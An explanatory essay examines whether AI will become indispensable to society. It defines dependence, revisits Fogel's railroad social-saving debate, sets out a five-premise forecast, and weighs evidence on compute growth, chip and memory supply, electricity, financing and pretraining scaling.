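# Will AI Become Indispensable to Society? The Forecast, Its Assumptions and the Evidence

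## What does it mean to say that AI will become indispensable, and what does that assume?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, translating, answering questions, recognising images and programming computers. Its use grew quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by the start of 2026. Many forecasters, companies and commentators think this growth will soon leave people, firms and governments unable to manage without AI, much as they cannot manage without electricity.

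A power cut at home prompted Heye to compare AI with electricity in *AI May Become as Essential as Electricity*. He expects AI to become part of cars, hospitals, business software, household appliances and schools without attracting much notice. He thinks "AI-powered" may one day sound as redundant as "electricity-powered".

As it stands, the comparison with electricity is hard to test because it combines three separate facts. Electricity is used almost everywhere, it is worth a great deal to its users, and losing it would be a disaster. AI could match electricity on one of these while falling well short on the others.

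### What today's AI systems are

The expectation rests mostly on general-purpose AI, which is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task. The core of such a system is a model, a network of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are stored as numbers. During training, developers feed the network an immense number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts these numbers when the network makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that the most demanding stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

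Inference means running a trained model. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, the model uses what it learned in training about geography, transport and food to produce an itinerary. A developer pays for a model's training once, but for inference every time someone uses it. Companies measure and price this use in tokens, which are pieces of text, often a short word or part of one. Some newer models write out many intermediate steps before answering, so a single question can use far more tokens than the user sees.

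Compute is the computing power used for training and inference, and engineers measure it in arithmetic operations or number of chips. Training and inference can use the same chips, so a shortage could delay better models and limit the use of existing ones.

Most people encounter AI as a chatbot, which lets them type or talk to a model. A model such as GPT-5 is only one part of the product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. An agent goes further than a chatbot by carrying out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents make plans, cope with uncertain outcomes and can hand parts of the work to other agents.

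AI is also built into products with other names. A shop's customer-service assistant may run on a model from a company its customers have never heard of, and a bank may use AI to monitor transactions for fraud. Someone who has never opened a chatbot can rely on AI without knowing it, so counts of chatbot users are a poor guide to how much a population relies on AI.

### Used, valuable, indispensable

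Adoption means that a person or organisation uses a technology at all, by some stated measure. The measure matters because a firm counts as an adopter in a loosely worded survey if one employee tried a chatbot last month. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population, both in the number of users and in how deeply they use it. Neither term describes how users would fare without the technology. Nearly everyone in rich countries once used free plastic carrier bags, for example, but the countries that banned them manage without them.

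A user is dependent on a technology when losing it would leave them worse off than before they adopted it, because skills or alternatives have disappeared in the meantime. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years and thrown away the maps is dependent in this sense, but can still stop and ask for directions. A technology is indispensable when losing it would do so much harm, even after people turn to the best available substitutes, that doing without it is not a practical choice. Insulin meets that standard for people with type 1 diabetes, who are a small part of the population. It also shows that a technology can be indispensable without creating dependence, because patients who lose their insulin are no worse off than they were before treatment, when their condition was fatal.

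These distinctions play out differently for a person, an organisation and a whole society.

| | Widely used | Valuable | Indispensable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Opens a chatbot most days | Gains more in time or quality than the subscription costs | Cannot hold a job or run daily life without AI, even after trying the alternatives |
| Organisation | Has AI in many of its processes | Earns or saves more than it spends, counting retraining and reorganisation | Cannot keep an essential service going without AI |
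| Society | Most people and firms use AI | Output, health or knowledge improves | Power, food, payments or medical care fail for many people, and nothing can take over in time |

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, describes severe dependence in individuals. Users in one group of conversations consulted the AI compulsively about medicine, law, parenting, work and relationships, and asked it to settle questions as small as "should I shower or eat first". They dismissed other sources of support and were acutely distressed at the thought of the AI being unavailable. The group illustrates the severe end of the range, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. It also doesn't establish that AI was indispensable to these people, because a doctor or a friend might have served them better, and part of their trouble was that they had stopped considering either.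 Economists measure how much a person would lose by going without something as "willingness to accept", the smallest payment for which the person would give it up for a stated period.

For organisations, the most useful ideas come from financial regulation. British regulators require financial firms to identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that they can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) applies the same approach to AI, proposing that firms classify each AI component by how critical it is and how easily they could substitute something else. Software that drafts marketing copy may be used all day and still be replaceable within hours. A firm depends more on an outside model that supports an important service if it has no rehearsed way to continue when the supplier withdraws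 or changes the model, however accurate and fair the model is. Shelby cites an official survey from November 2024 in which around three quarters of firms in British finance already used AI, but that figure doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of use.

He also points out that a firm can lose an AI system without any visible breakdown, when it can no longer trust the system's output. A lender's model may go on scoring every application on time while the decisions get steadily worse, because the lender is moving into a new group of customers for whom the model is inaccurate. Availability monitors would show no fault, and staff who no longer know how to judge a loan themselves may take a long time to notice.

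According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the harm a disruption does to a whole society depends on which functions it hits, how long it lasts and what alternatives remain. The paper describes two ways that trouble in AI could reach several vital services at once. The services may share a weakness, such as the same automated component, and fail under the same conditions, or one service may fail and cause another that relies on it to fail too. These problems have different remedies, but an investigator cannot tell which one occurred just from seeing several services fail together.

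AI can be indispensable at one of the three levels but not at another. Suppose a lender decides every loan with one outside model and has let its loan officers go. If the model disappeared, the lender would have to stop lending, so AI is indispensable to that firm. But its customers could borrow from a rival, with little effect on the country. Now suppose ten large banks each use AI for lending and have a tested plan to switch to a second supplier within a day. Each bank looks safe on its own, but if all ten plan to switch to the same supplier, or if both suppliers run on the same data centres, one failure could halt lending nationwide. Shelby makes the general point that when a sector builds on the same few models, it acquires a shared dependency that no single firm can see from its own position. Combining firms' assessments of themselves therefore won't show how exposed the country is.

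### Fogel's railroads

Economic historians have had a similar argument about railroads. In a review essay, the economic historian Lance Davis recalls that until about 1960 hardly anyone in the field doubted that railroads had been indispensable to American growth in the nineteenth century, a belief known as the "Axiom of Indispensability". The economist Robert Fogel tested it in his 1964 book *Railroads and American Economic Growth* by asking what it would have cost to do the railroads' work without them, rather than describing everything they did.

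His measure was the social saving: the extra cost of doing the same work by the next best means. In its simplest form,

social saving = (unit cost by the alternative − unit cost by the new technology) × quantity

Suppose a railroad carries a million tons at $3 a ton and a canal could have carried them at $5. The social saving is $2 million. Neither the railroad's revenue of $3 million nor the value of the cargo, which may be many times that, is part of the calculation. A technology can carry nearly all of a country's freight and still have a small social saving if the alternative is almost as good.

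Fogel estimated this for 1890. For long-distance trade, he compared the cheapest ways of shipping wheat, corn, beef and pork from the Midwest to the East and South with and without rail, using a sample of 30 out of 825 possible routes. He adjusted the price of water transport to include costs that freight rates leave out, such as lost cargo, slow delivery, extra haulage by wagon and the months when canals froze. The saving from rail came to 0.6 percent of gross national product (GNP). For shorter trips within regions, he used the value of farmland that would have been too remote to farm without a railroad, and arrived at 2.1 percent, or about 1 percent if Americans had responded by digging more canals and improving roads. Davis notes a minor flaw in the long-distance estimate, which is that Fogel described a mathematical method for finding the cheapest routes but used the routes he supposed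 it would give, without solving the problem.

The two main figures add up to 2.7 percent. Fogel put the railroads' whole contribution at no more than 5 percent, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux*. Davis expresses the conclusion as a delay of about three months. Without railroads, Americans would have reached the income per head of January 1, 1890 by March 31 of that year.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) later changed the method in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*. In effect, they objected to studying places one at a time, because a new line also affects counties far from the track. They built a database of railroads and waterways, calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and summarized each county's position in a single number, its market access. They then estimated how much farmland values rose as market access improved between 1870 and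 1890. From this they calculated that farmland would have lost 60 percent of its value if every railroad had vanished. They found that feasible new canals or better country roads would have made up little of the loss, whereas Fogel was much more hopeful about these alternatives.

The 60 percent loss in farmland value amounts to 3.2 percent of the national economy, close to Fogel's 2.7 percent. The percentage is much smaller because the price of land reflects many years of future income, and farmland was only part of the economy. A landowner in Iowa could reasonably have called the railroad indispensable, but that would not have been a reasonable claim about the country as a whole.

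The larger revision came later, when Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, studied factories instead of farms and dropped the assumption that the rest of the economy was working efficiently. Chicago Booth Review's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* (2023) gives the example of a county with one dominant textile company, which makes too little cloth and charges too much for it. When a railroad leads that company to expand, each extra bolt is worth more than it costs to make, and a comparison of freight rates does not count this gain. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railroads, but with the same population, the country's productivity in 1890, measured as the value of output minus the cost of inputs, would have been 5.5 percent lower, on top of Fogel's 2.7 percent. The loss rises to 27 percent if fewer people would have lived in a United States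 without railroads, because immigrants would have gone wherever they could live equally well.

So estimates for the same railroads in the same year range from under 3 percent to 27 percent, mostly because they make different assumptions about what everybody else would have done without them. Fogel's social saving had served as an upper limit on a technology's importance, but Hornbeck and Rotemberg show that the importance can exceed it when the technology stimulates other activity that was too small to begin with. They also estimate that the railroads captured only 7 percent of the annual return that society earned on them, so the revenue of AI companies may be a poor guide to how much people would miss AI.

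This test also differs from the everyday meaning of "cannot do without". Fogel imagined a country that had never had railroads and had built its farms and towns around water transport. A country that lost its railroads overnight would have been much worse off, with farms and towns in the wrong places and too few boats. The long-run loss and the sudden loss are both legitimate measures, and for AI they could differ widely. A company that lost AI might be only slightly less productive after a year of rehiring and retraining, but go bankrupt before the year was over.

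### Five premises

Behind the expectation that AI will become indispensable there is usually an argument like this one, though few people set it out in full:

1. The supply of compute keeps growing.
2. More compute yields systems capable and reliable enough for important work.
3. These systems become cheap enough to run everywhere.
4. People and institutions adopt them soon.
5. Use becomes dependence, to the point where going back is no longer a practical choice.

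Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Compute could keep growing while models still make too many errors for a hospital to accept. A popular measure of progress, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An employer who needs the task done correctly 999 times in 1,000 learns little from this measure. Reliable systems could also stay expensive if the number of tokens used per task rises faster than the price per token falls.

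Adoption has its own obstacles. AI's advocates often call it a general-purpose technology, meaning that, like electricity, it has uses across most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Such technologies tend to need complementary investment in training, reorganisation, data and equipment, which users have to pay for before they see any benefit. People who regard AI as a normal technology expect this process to take decades. Even a firm that has adopted AI everywhere may keep enough trained staff and backup suppliers to do without it.

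The length of the chain matters more than most people expect. Suppose somebody gives each premise an 80 percent chance, where each figure takes for granted that the earlier premises have come true. After two premises the chance that everything has held is 64 percent, after three 51, after four 41, and after five

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Someone who thinks each of the five premises is about 80 percent likely should therefore give the whole chain only about one chance in three. The chain reaches even odds if each premise is about 87 percent likely, and 77 percent if each is 95 percent likely.

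The 80 percent figures are only an illustration, and it is easy to forget that they are conditional. The premises support one another. For example, a hospital is more likely to adopt AI in a world where AI is already reliable and cheap than in today's world. Anyone who estimates each premise separately, based on the world today, and then multiplies the estimates will probably get a number that is too low.

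A better reply to the calculation is that not all the premises are necessary. The 33 percent is the chance that all five come true, and it is a minimum for the chance that AI becomes indispensable, because that could happen even if some of them failed. The supply of compute might stall, and people might still build their work around existing systems until they could not go back. In the example, a stall has a probability of 20 percent. If AI had a 30 percent chance of becoming indispensable despite a stall, that would add 6 points, for a total of 39 percent. Or AI might become reliable but stay expensive, which has a probability of about 13 percent in the example (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). A society could still come to rely on costly AI in its power grid and banks, even if most households never paid for any. If AI became indispensable in half of such cases, the total would reach about 45 percent.

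The weight the stalled-compute route deserves depends on whether a stall would only stop the largest training runs from growing or would involve a general shortage of chips. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and letting them compute for longer on each question, rather than from making models larger. They also describe distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot by itself improve the best systems, but it can make existing abilities cheaper and more widespread. This is good evidence that AI could keep improving and spreading if the largest training runs stopped growing, but weaker evidence that it could do so during a general chip shortage, because a model that computes for longer on each question needs more chips for every user.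 Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, a continuation and a dramatic acceleration of progress all plausible between now and 2030.

The last premise, that use turns into dependence, is the hardest to do without. If it is false, AI can still become indispensable in the way insulin is, by doing something vital that nothing else can do. That is implausible for drafting letters, since people wrote their own a few years ago. It is easier to imagine in medicine, although if AI designed a drug that patients could not live without, they would from then on need the drug rather than the AI.

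## Can the supply of computing power keep growing?

The forecast's first premise is that the supply of compute will keep growing. Engineers often count AI compute in units of one common chip, Nvidia's H100, so a chip that does six times as many operations a second counts as six. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to roughly 20 million H100s, and the world's stock had tripled in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates many of its chip figures from company accounts because chip companies rarely publish how many they sell.

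Anyone who looks up how fast AI compute is growing will find several different answers, because the rates measure different things. These are Epoch's main ones:

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest training runs | about 5 times, since 2020 |
| All the compute OpenAI uses | about 4 times, in 2024 and 2025 |
| World stock of AI compute | about 3 times, in 2025 |
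| Compute added each quarter | about 2.5 times, since 2024 |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | about 1.7 times |

Spending grows more slowly than either the stock of compute or the additions to it because a dollar buys more compute every year, about 30 percent more by Epoch AI's estimate. Spending growth of 1.7-fold a year therefore implies that quarterly additions grow about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), a little below the 2.5-fold that Epoch AI measures. Those additions grew about sixfold in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. The stock responds slowly to changes in additions, so it could still triple in 2025, but its growth will settle towards 2.5-fold a year if additions keep growing at that rate. There are hints that growth in additions is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next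 generation of chips, Rubin, appear in its accounts.

OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than the world's total because the company has taken a larger share of the chips. Its data centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew faster than its power capacity, roughly 17-fold over the two years, because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to running smaller companies' models or selecting which posts and advertisements to show people.

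Training runs have grown faster still, at about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI, and they too had room to expand. Epoch's *AI in 2030*, a long report on whether the trends can last, calculated that a single leading run used only about 2.5 percent of the capacity installed at the time.

These gaps between growth rates cannot last. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, two leading companies together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Within five years they hold about 80 percent. From then on, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's.

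Operations per second are also an imperfect measure of what users get. When a chip runs an agent, its speed depends heavily on how quickly it fetches data from memory and exchanges data with other chips. When these speeds are counted too, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### How the AI 2027 forecast gets to 40-fold

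AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes far more capable than any human researcher by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which provides the scenario's estimates of computing power, projects that the leading AI company's computing power will grow 40-fold between December 2024 and December 2027. Dean derives this figure from the growth rates of the world's total computing power and the company's share of it.

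Dean starts with the quality of the chips. In Epoch's historical trend, it improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, and he checks this against Nvidia's plans. The Rubin chip should do about six times as many operations a second as the H100, but is also about 2.4 times as large. It should therefore do about 2.5 times as much per unit of area, which over three years is close to a factor of 1.35 a year.

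Next comes the number of chips. Dean expects manufacturers to double their raw capacity each year at the two tightest steps, packaging and memory. He then divides by 1.2, because each generation is harder to make than the last, and arrives at about 1.65. Multiplying the two parts gives the growth of the world's stock:

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25

For the company's share he uses OpenAI as the example. It begins with about 5 percent of the world's compute and reaches 15 to 20 percent by the end of 2027, which is growth of about 1.5 times a year. Over three years:

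2.25³ × 1.5³ ≈ 11.4 × 3.4 ≈ 38

Dean rounds the two factors to 10 and 4 and multiplies them to get 40. The company goes from around half a million H100 chips to between 15 and 20 million.

The forecast for the world's stock of computing power is more trustworthy than the forecast for one company's share of it. Growth in the stock depends on the plans of a few manufacturers, some of which are public, but growth in the share depends on a guess that investors will back one or two companies heavily enough to crowd out the rest. Early evidence is fairly close to Dean's guess. In 2025 the world's stock tripled and OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled, so its share rose by about a third, where Dean assumed it would rise by half. Dean also expects the company to keep a growing fraction of its compute for its own research, so although its total rises 40-fold, the amount serving customers rises only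 about 27-fold, from 75,000 H100s to 2 million.

The forecast also includes a slowdown, which is easy to miss because it comes just after the scenario ends. Dean expects that after 2027 AI will have used up the spare capacity in the factories that make the processors themselves, and that chip production will then grow about 1.25 times a year, down from 1.65. The world's stock of compute would then grow by 1.35 × 1.25 ≈ 1.7 times a year. The leading company's share can't keep growing 1.5-fold a year either, since a company with 20 percent of the world's compute would pass 100 percent after four years. So even if the forecast held, the leading company's compute would soon be growing about 1.7 times a year instead of 3.4.

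### Packaging and memory

An AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, all of which are hard to make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these processors from silicon wafers. Stacks of memory feed the processor data, and the packaging joins the two so closely that the data can move between them fast enough.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor output. AI companies can therefore get more processors by outbidding phone and laptop makers for factory time. But because AI chips already use most of the packaging and high-bandwidth memory, their supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers open new production lines for those components.

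TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity quickly. It could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Using the midpoint of each range, capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. The 2025 growth is close to the doubling that Dean assumed before his allowance for difficulty.

Memory supply looks tighter. Three companies make most of it, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes memory as perhaps the most binding constraint on production in late 2025. That December, a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the largest in 25 years in the industry. The shortage shows up in the cost of a chip's components, where memory's share rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. High prices give the memory companies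 a strong reason to expand, so the shortage is unlikely to stay this severe until 2030, but it could easily hold growth down for a year or two.

### Electricity

In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales 2026) reports the same projection as a doubling of demand, backed by $4 trillion of spending. It also counts 93 large AI sites with a combined planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, if developers built every planned data centre, those centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak (Eastmoney 2026, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*).

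Data centres' electricity use is projected only to double by 2030, even though the industry adds 2.5 times as much compute each year as the year before. This is partly because the total includes ordinary data centres. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use rose 17 percent in 2025 across all data centres and 50 percent in those focused on AI. Chips have also been getting about 40 percent more efficient each year.

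These facts explain only some of the difference. For compute to grow 2.5-fold a year with chips improving at that pace, power for AI would have to grow by

2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times a year

The IEA expects much less growth. In an April 2026 report, it projected that AI's electricity demand would triple by 2030, according to w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). Tripling over five years means growing about 25 percent a year. If chips also become 1.4 times as efficient each year, compute can grow about 1.75-fold a year (1.25 × 1.4), or 16-fold in five years. Epoch's trend of 2.5-fold growth a year would multiply it nearly 100-fold. That trend can fit within the IEA's projection only if chip efficiency improves much faster than it has so far.

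The lower figure is not a physical limit, though. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) notes that the IEA cites bottlenecks as a reason to doubt more aggressive scenarios. Wealthy companies are working to get round those bottlenecks.

The difficulty is getting enough power to each site, rather than generating enough nationally. Dean expected AI to need about 50 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2027, only around 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. But each data centre needs lines and transformers that can carry its power, and local opposition may delay it further. Developers can respond by spreading work over several sites, or by paying for land that already has a large grid connection. The best-placed projects still move fast. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months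 since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows, using satellite images and permits, that some of the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

### Money

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimates as much as $50 billion. At those prices, the 50 gigawatts of large AI sites would cost between $1.9 trillion and $2.5 trillion.

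Until recently the big cloud companies could pay for their share of this from the cash their businesses brought in. In June 2026 Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to fund further growth from savings, new shares or debt. The Information argues that capital has therefore become the main bottleneck, ahead of compute. It made this argument when introducing a discussion with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which face this problem more than most companies because they have to raise large sums to build data centres.

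Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on one detailed case. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. By August 2026 Epoch could trace nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan.

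The largest piece is $34.5 billion for AI chips designed by Google. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest. Lenders wanted 8.5 percent on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no such protection and is repaid last. A further $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

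Anthropic has thus committed to years of payments, most of which it could not have made from its revenue when it made the plan. So far its customers have supplied the money. Its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

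The case is good evidence that lenders will fund a company growing this fast when its suppliers carry part of the risk, but much weaker evidence of what would happen in a bad year. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Broadcom would have to honour its guarantee just as its own chip sales were falling. Epoch's analysis also predates the fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026. Lower share prices don't cancel signed leases, but they make issuing new shares a more expensive way to raise money, and lenders may well want closer to 8.5 percent on the next deal.

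### What has to hold until 2030

In *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch projects that if every trend continues, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when the report was written. This matches five years of fourfold annual growth (4⁵ = 1,024). The chip cluster to train one such model would cost around $200 billion. Epoch thinks developers can make up for the shortage of human-written text with images, video and AI-generated data, and it expects enough power to be available. It says the trend could plausibly break if investors or governments turned against it, if chips or energy ran short, or if AI research itself changed. For example, AI might come to do most of the research, which could speed progress up.

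Growth in computing power depends above all on continued investment. Epoch's case for that investment is that the leading AI companies' revenue was tripling each year and, at that rate, would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Revenue was still keeping pace with that trend in mid-2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the twelve months to August, and Anthropic's was growing faster.

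Data centre spending is growing too, and Bank of America expects it to reach $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion by 2028. Recovering $1 trillion spent on chips and buildings within five years would take $200 billion a year in revenue, on top of the money needed for electricity, staff and profit. Another $1 trillion spent the next year would add $200 billion to that annual figure. Cloud customers and advertisers will cover some of this, because much of the equipment serves them, but most of the revenue growth has to come from AI products. If OpenAI's revenue tripled every year for three more years, it would exceed $1 trillion a year.

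Revenue on that scale requires AI to be in use almost everywhere. This makes the argument circular, because investors pay for data centres in the expectation of wide use, and AI can reach wide use only if somebody pays for the data centres. *AI in 2030* explicitly describes a loop in which more compute leads to better AI, better AI has more economic value, and the prospect of that value justifies more compute.

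Planned spending is poor evidence that AI will become indispensable, because it rests on the expectation that people will need AI. Citing $2 trillion of planned data centres to show that everyone will need AI, and then citing that need to show that the data centres will get built, counts one belief twice. Building ahead of demand is not illogical, and the expectation can fulfil itself. But if use falls short, revenue disappoints, lenders withdraw, and the AI that people would have adopted arrives later or costs more. Railroad track lasted for decades after its investors lost their money, whereas leading chips have stayed in use for training the best models for only about four years.

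Growth becomes harder to sustain once the leading companies can no longer take a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI calculates that to keep their compute quadrupling, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 8 percent of current world output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI itself starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

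### Which limit comes first

People disagree about whether memory, the grid or capital is the real bottleneck, partly because they disagree about timing. Memory and chip packaging limited supply in 2025, and probably still did in 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, as happens when customers compete for too few working chips. One would not expect that rise if money or customers were already short.

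Grid connections are likely to matter more as the very large sites planned for the next few years start operating. Chips equivalent to 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. The gap between chips sold and chips running could be ordinary delay, but if it widened while sales kept rising, a shortage of power would be the most likely cause.

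Funding will probably be the last constraint to limit the growth of computing power, some time after 2027, but it could do so the most abruptly. Memory factories and power lines are slow to build but rarely disappear, so they slow growth without reversing it, whereas investors can change their minds within a quarter.

A slowdown from any of these causes would mainly delay the date when AI could become indispensable. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens once the world has 100 times as much compute as it has now. If the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that takes five years. At 1.7-fold, roughly the rate implied by both Dean's post-2027 figures and the IEA's projection, it takes almost nine. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving by 30 percent a year, it would take about 14 years, assuming no old chips were retired. Better algorithms would shorten all three periods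 by getting more out of each chip. Epoch likewise says that a slowdown around 2029 would not be a "wall", since companies could go on adding chips and training new models on a flat budget.

So a shortage of memory or power could easily prevent AI from becoming indispensable by 2030 without ruling it out by 2040. A lack of compute would rule out 2040 as well only if growth stopped before there was enough for dependable systems, and forecasts of chips or electricity cannot show how much is enough.

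## Does more computing power make AI reliable enough to depend on?

The forecast's second premise is that more computing power makes AI systems capable and reliable enough for important work. The main evidence is a set of patterns called scaling laws, which relate the computing power used to train a model to the size of its errors.

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token in an immense amount of text. Engineers call a model's average prediction error the loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that they calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

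In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute, data and model size. The podcast CoRecursive uses their charts to explain why adding more chips worked so well. For compute, the law has this form:

loss = a × compute^(−b)

If b is about 0.046, close to the early estimates, ten times the compute cuts the loss by a tenth. A loss of 1.00 would fall to 0.90 with ten times the compute, 0.81 with a hundred times and 0.73 with a thousand times. If the first training run cost $1 million, the last would cost $1 billion, and the final tenfold increase in compute would reduce the loss slightly less than the first increase did.

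Compute therefore has to keep multiplying for the loss to keep falling at a steady pace. In the largest training runs, it has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 17 months. After 2027, limited supplies of chips and power may slow growth to 1.7-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would then take more than four years.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

AI companies usually keep their loss figures secret, but OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record on November 22, 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a better predictor on a very large amount of data. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and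 Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A model that always gave the right token a 37 percent chance would have a loss of 0.99, and one that always gave it a 47 percent chance would have a loss of 0.76. Nobody could have predicted from those two percentages that the second model would do new mathematics.

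METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, analysed the record two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the earlier rate and six months at the later one.

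More compute alone cannot explain such a sharp change. If fivefold annual growth in OpenAI's training compute had produced the slower rate, then under a power law, compute would have to grow 5⁷-fold, or about 78,000-fold, every year to make the loss fall seven times as fast. Either OpenAI's methods improved abruptly or something had held its pretraining back before 2026.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a good case that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute in quick succession. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports this account, noting that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about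 0.06 a year. If some of 2026's progress was delayed from earlier years, that average is a better guide to the long-run pace than the 0.156 that METR calculated for 2026 alone. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the trend is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

If catching up explains much of the acceleration, the recent pace will not last. Pachocki thinks another rapid series of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the research. A few months of data from one company are too little to show which view is right.

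### Better methods or more compute

OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, which would let outsiders judge how much of the improvement came from better methods.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his colleague Han tried to separate the causes of progress by combining model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on these combinations and tested them mostly with multiple-choice questions. They estimated that better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient. Compute that grows fivefold a year increases more than 15,000-fold in six years, which suggests that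 most of the progress came from compute.

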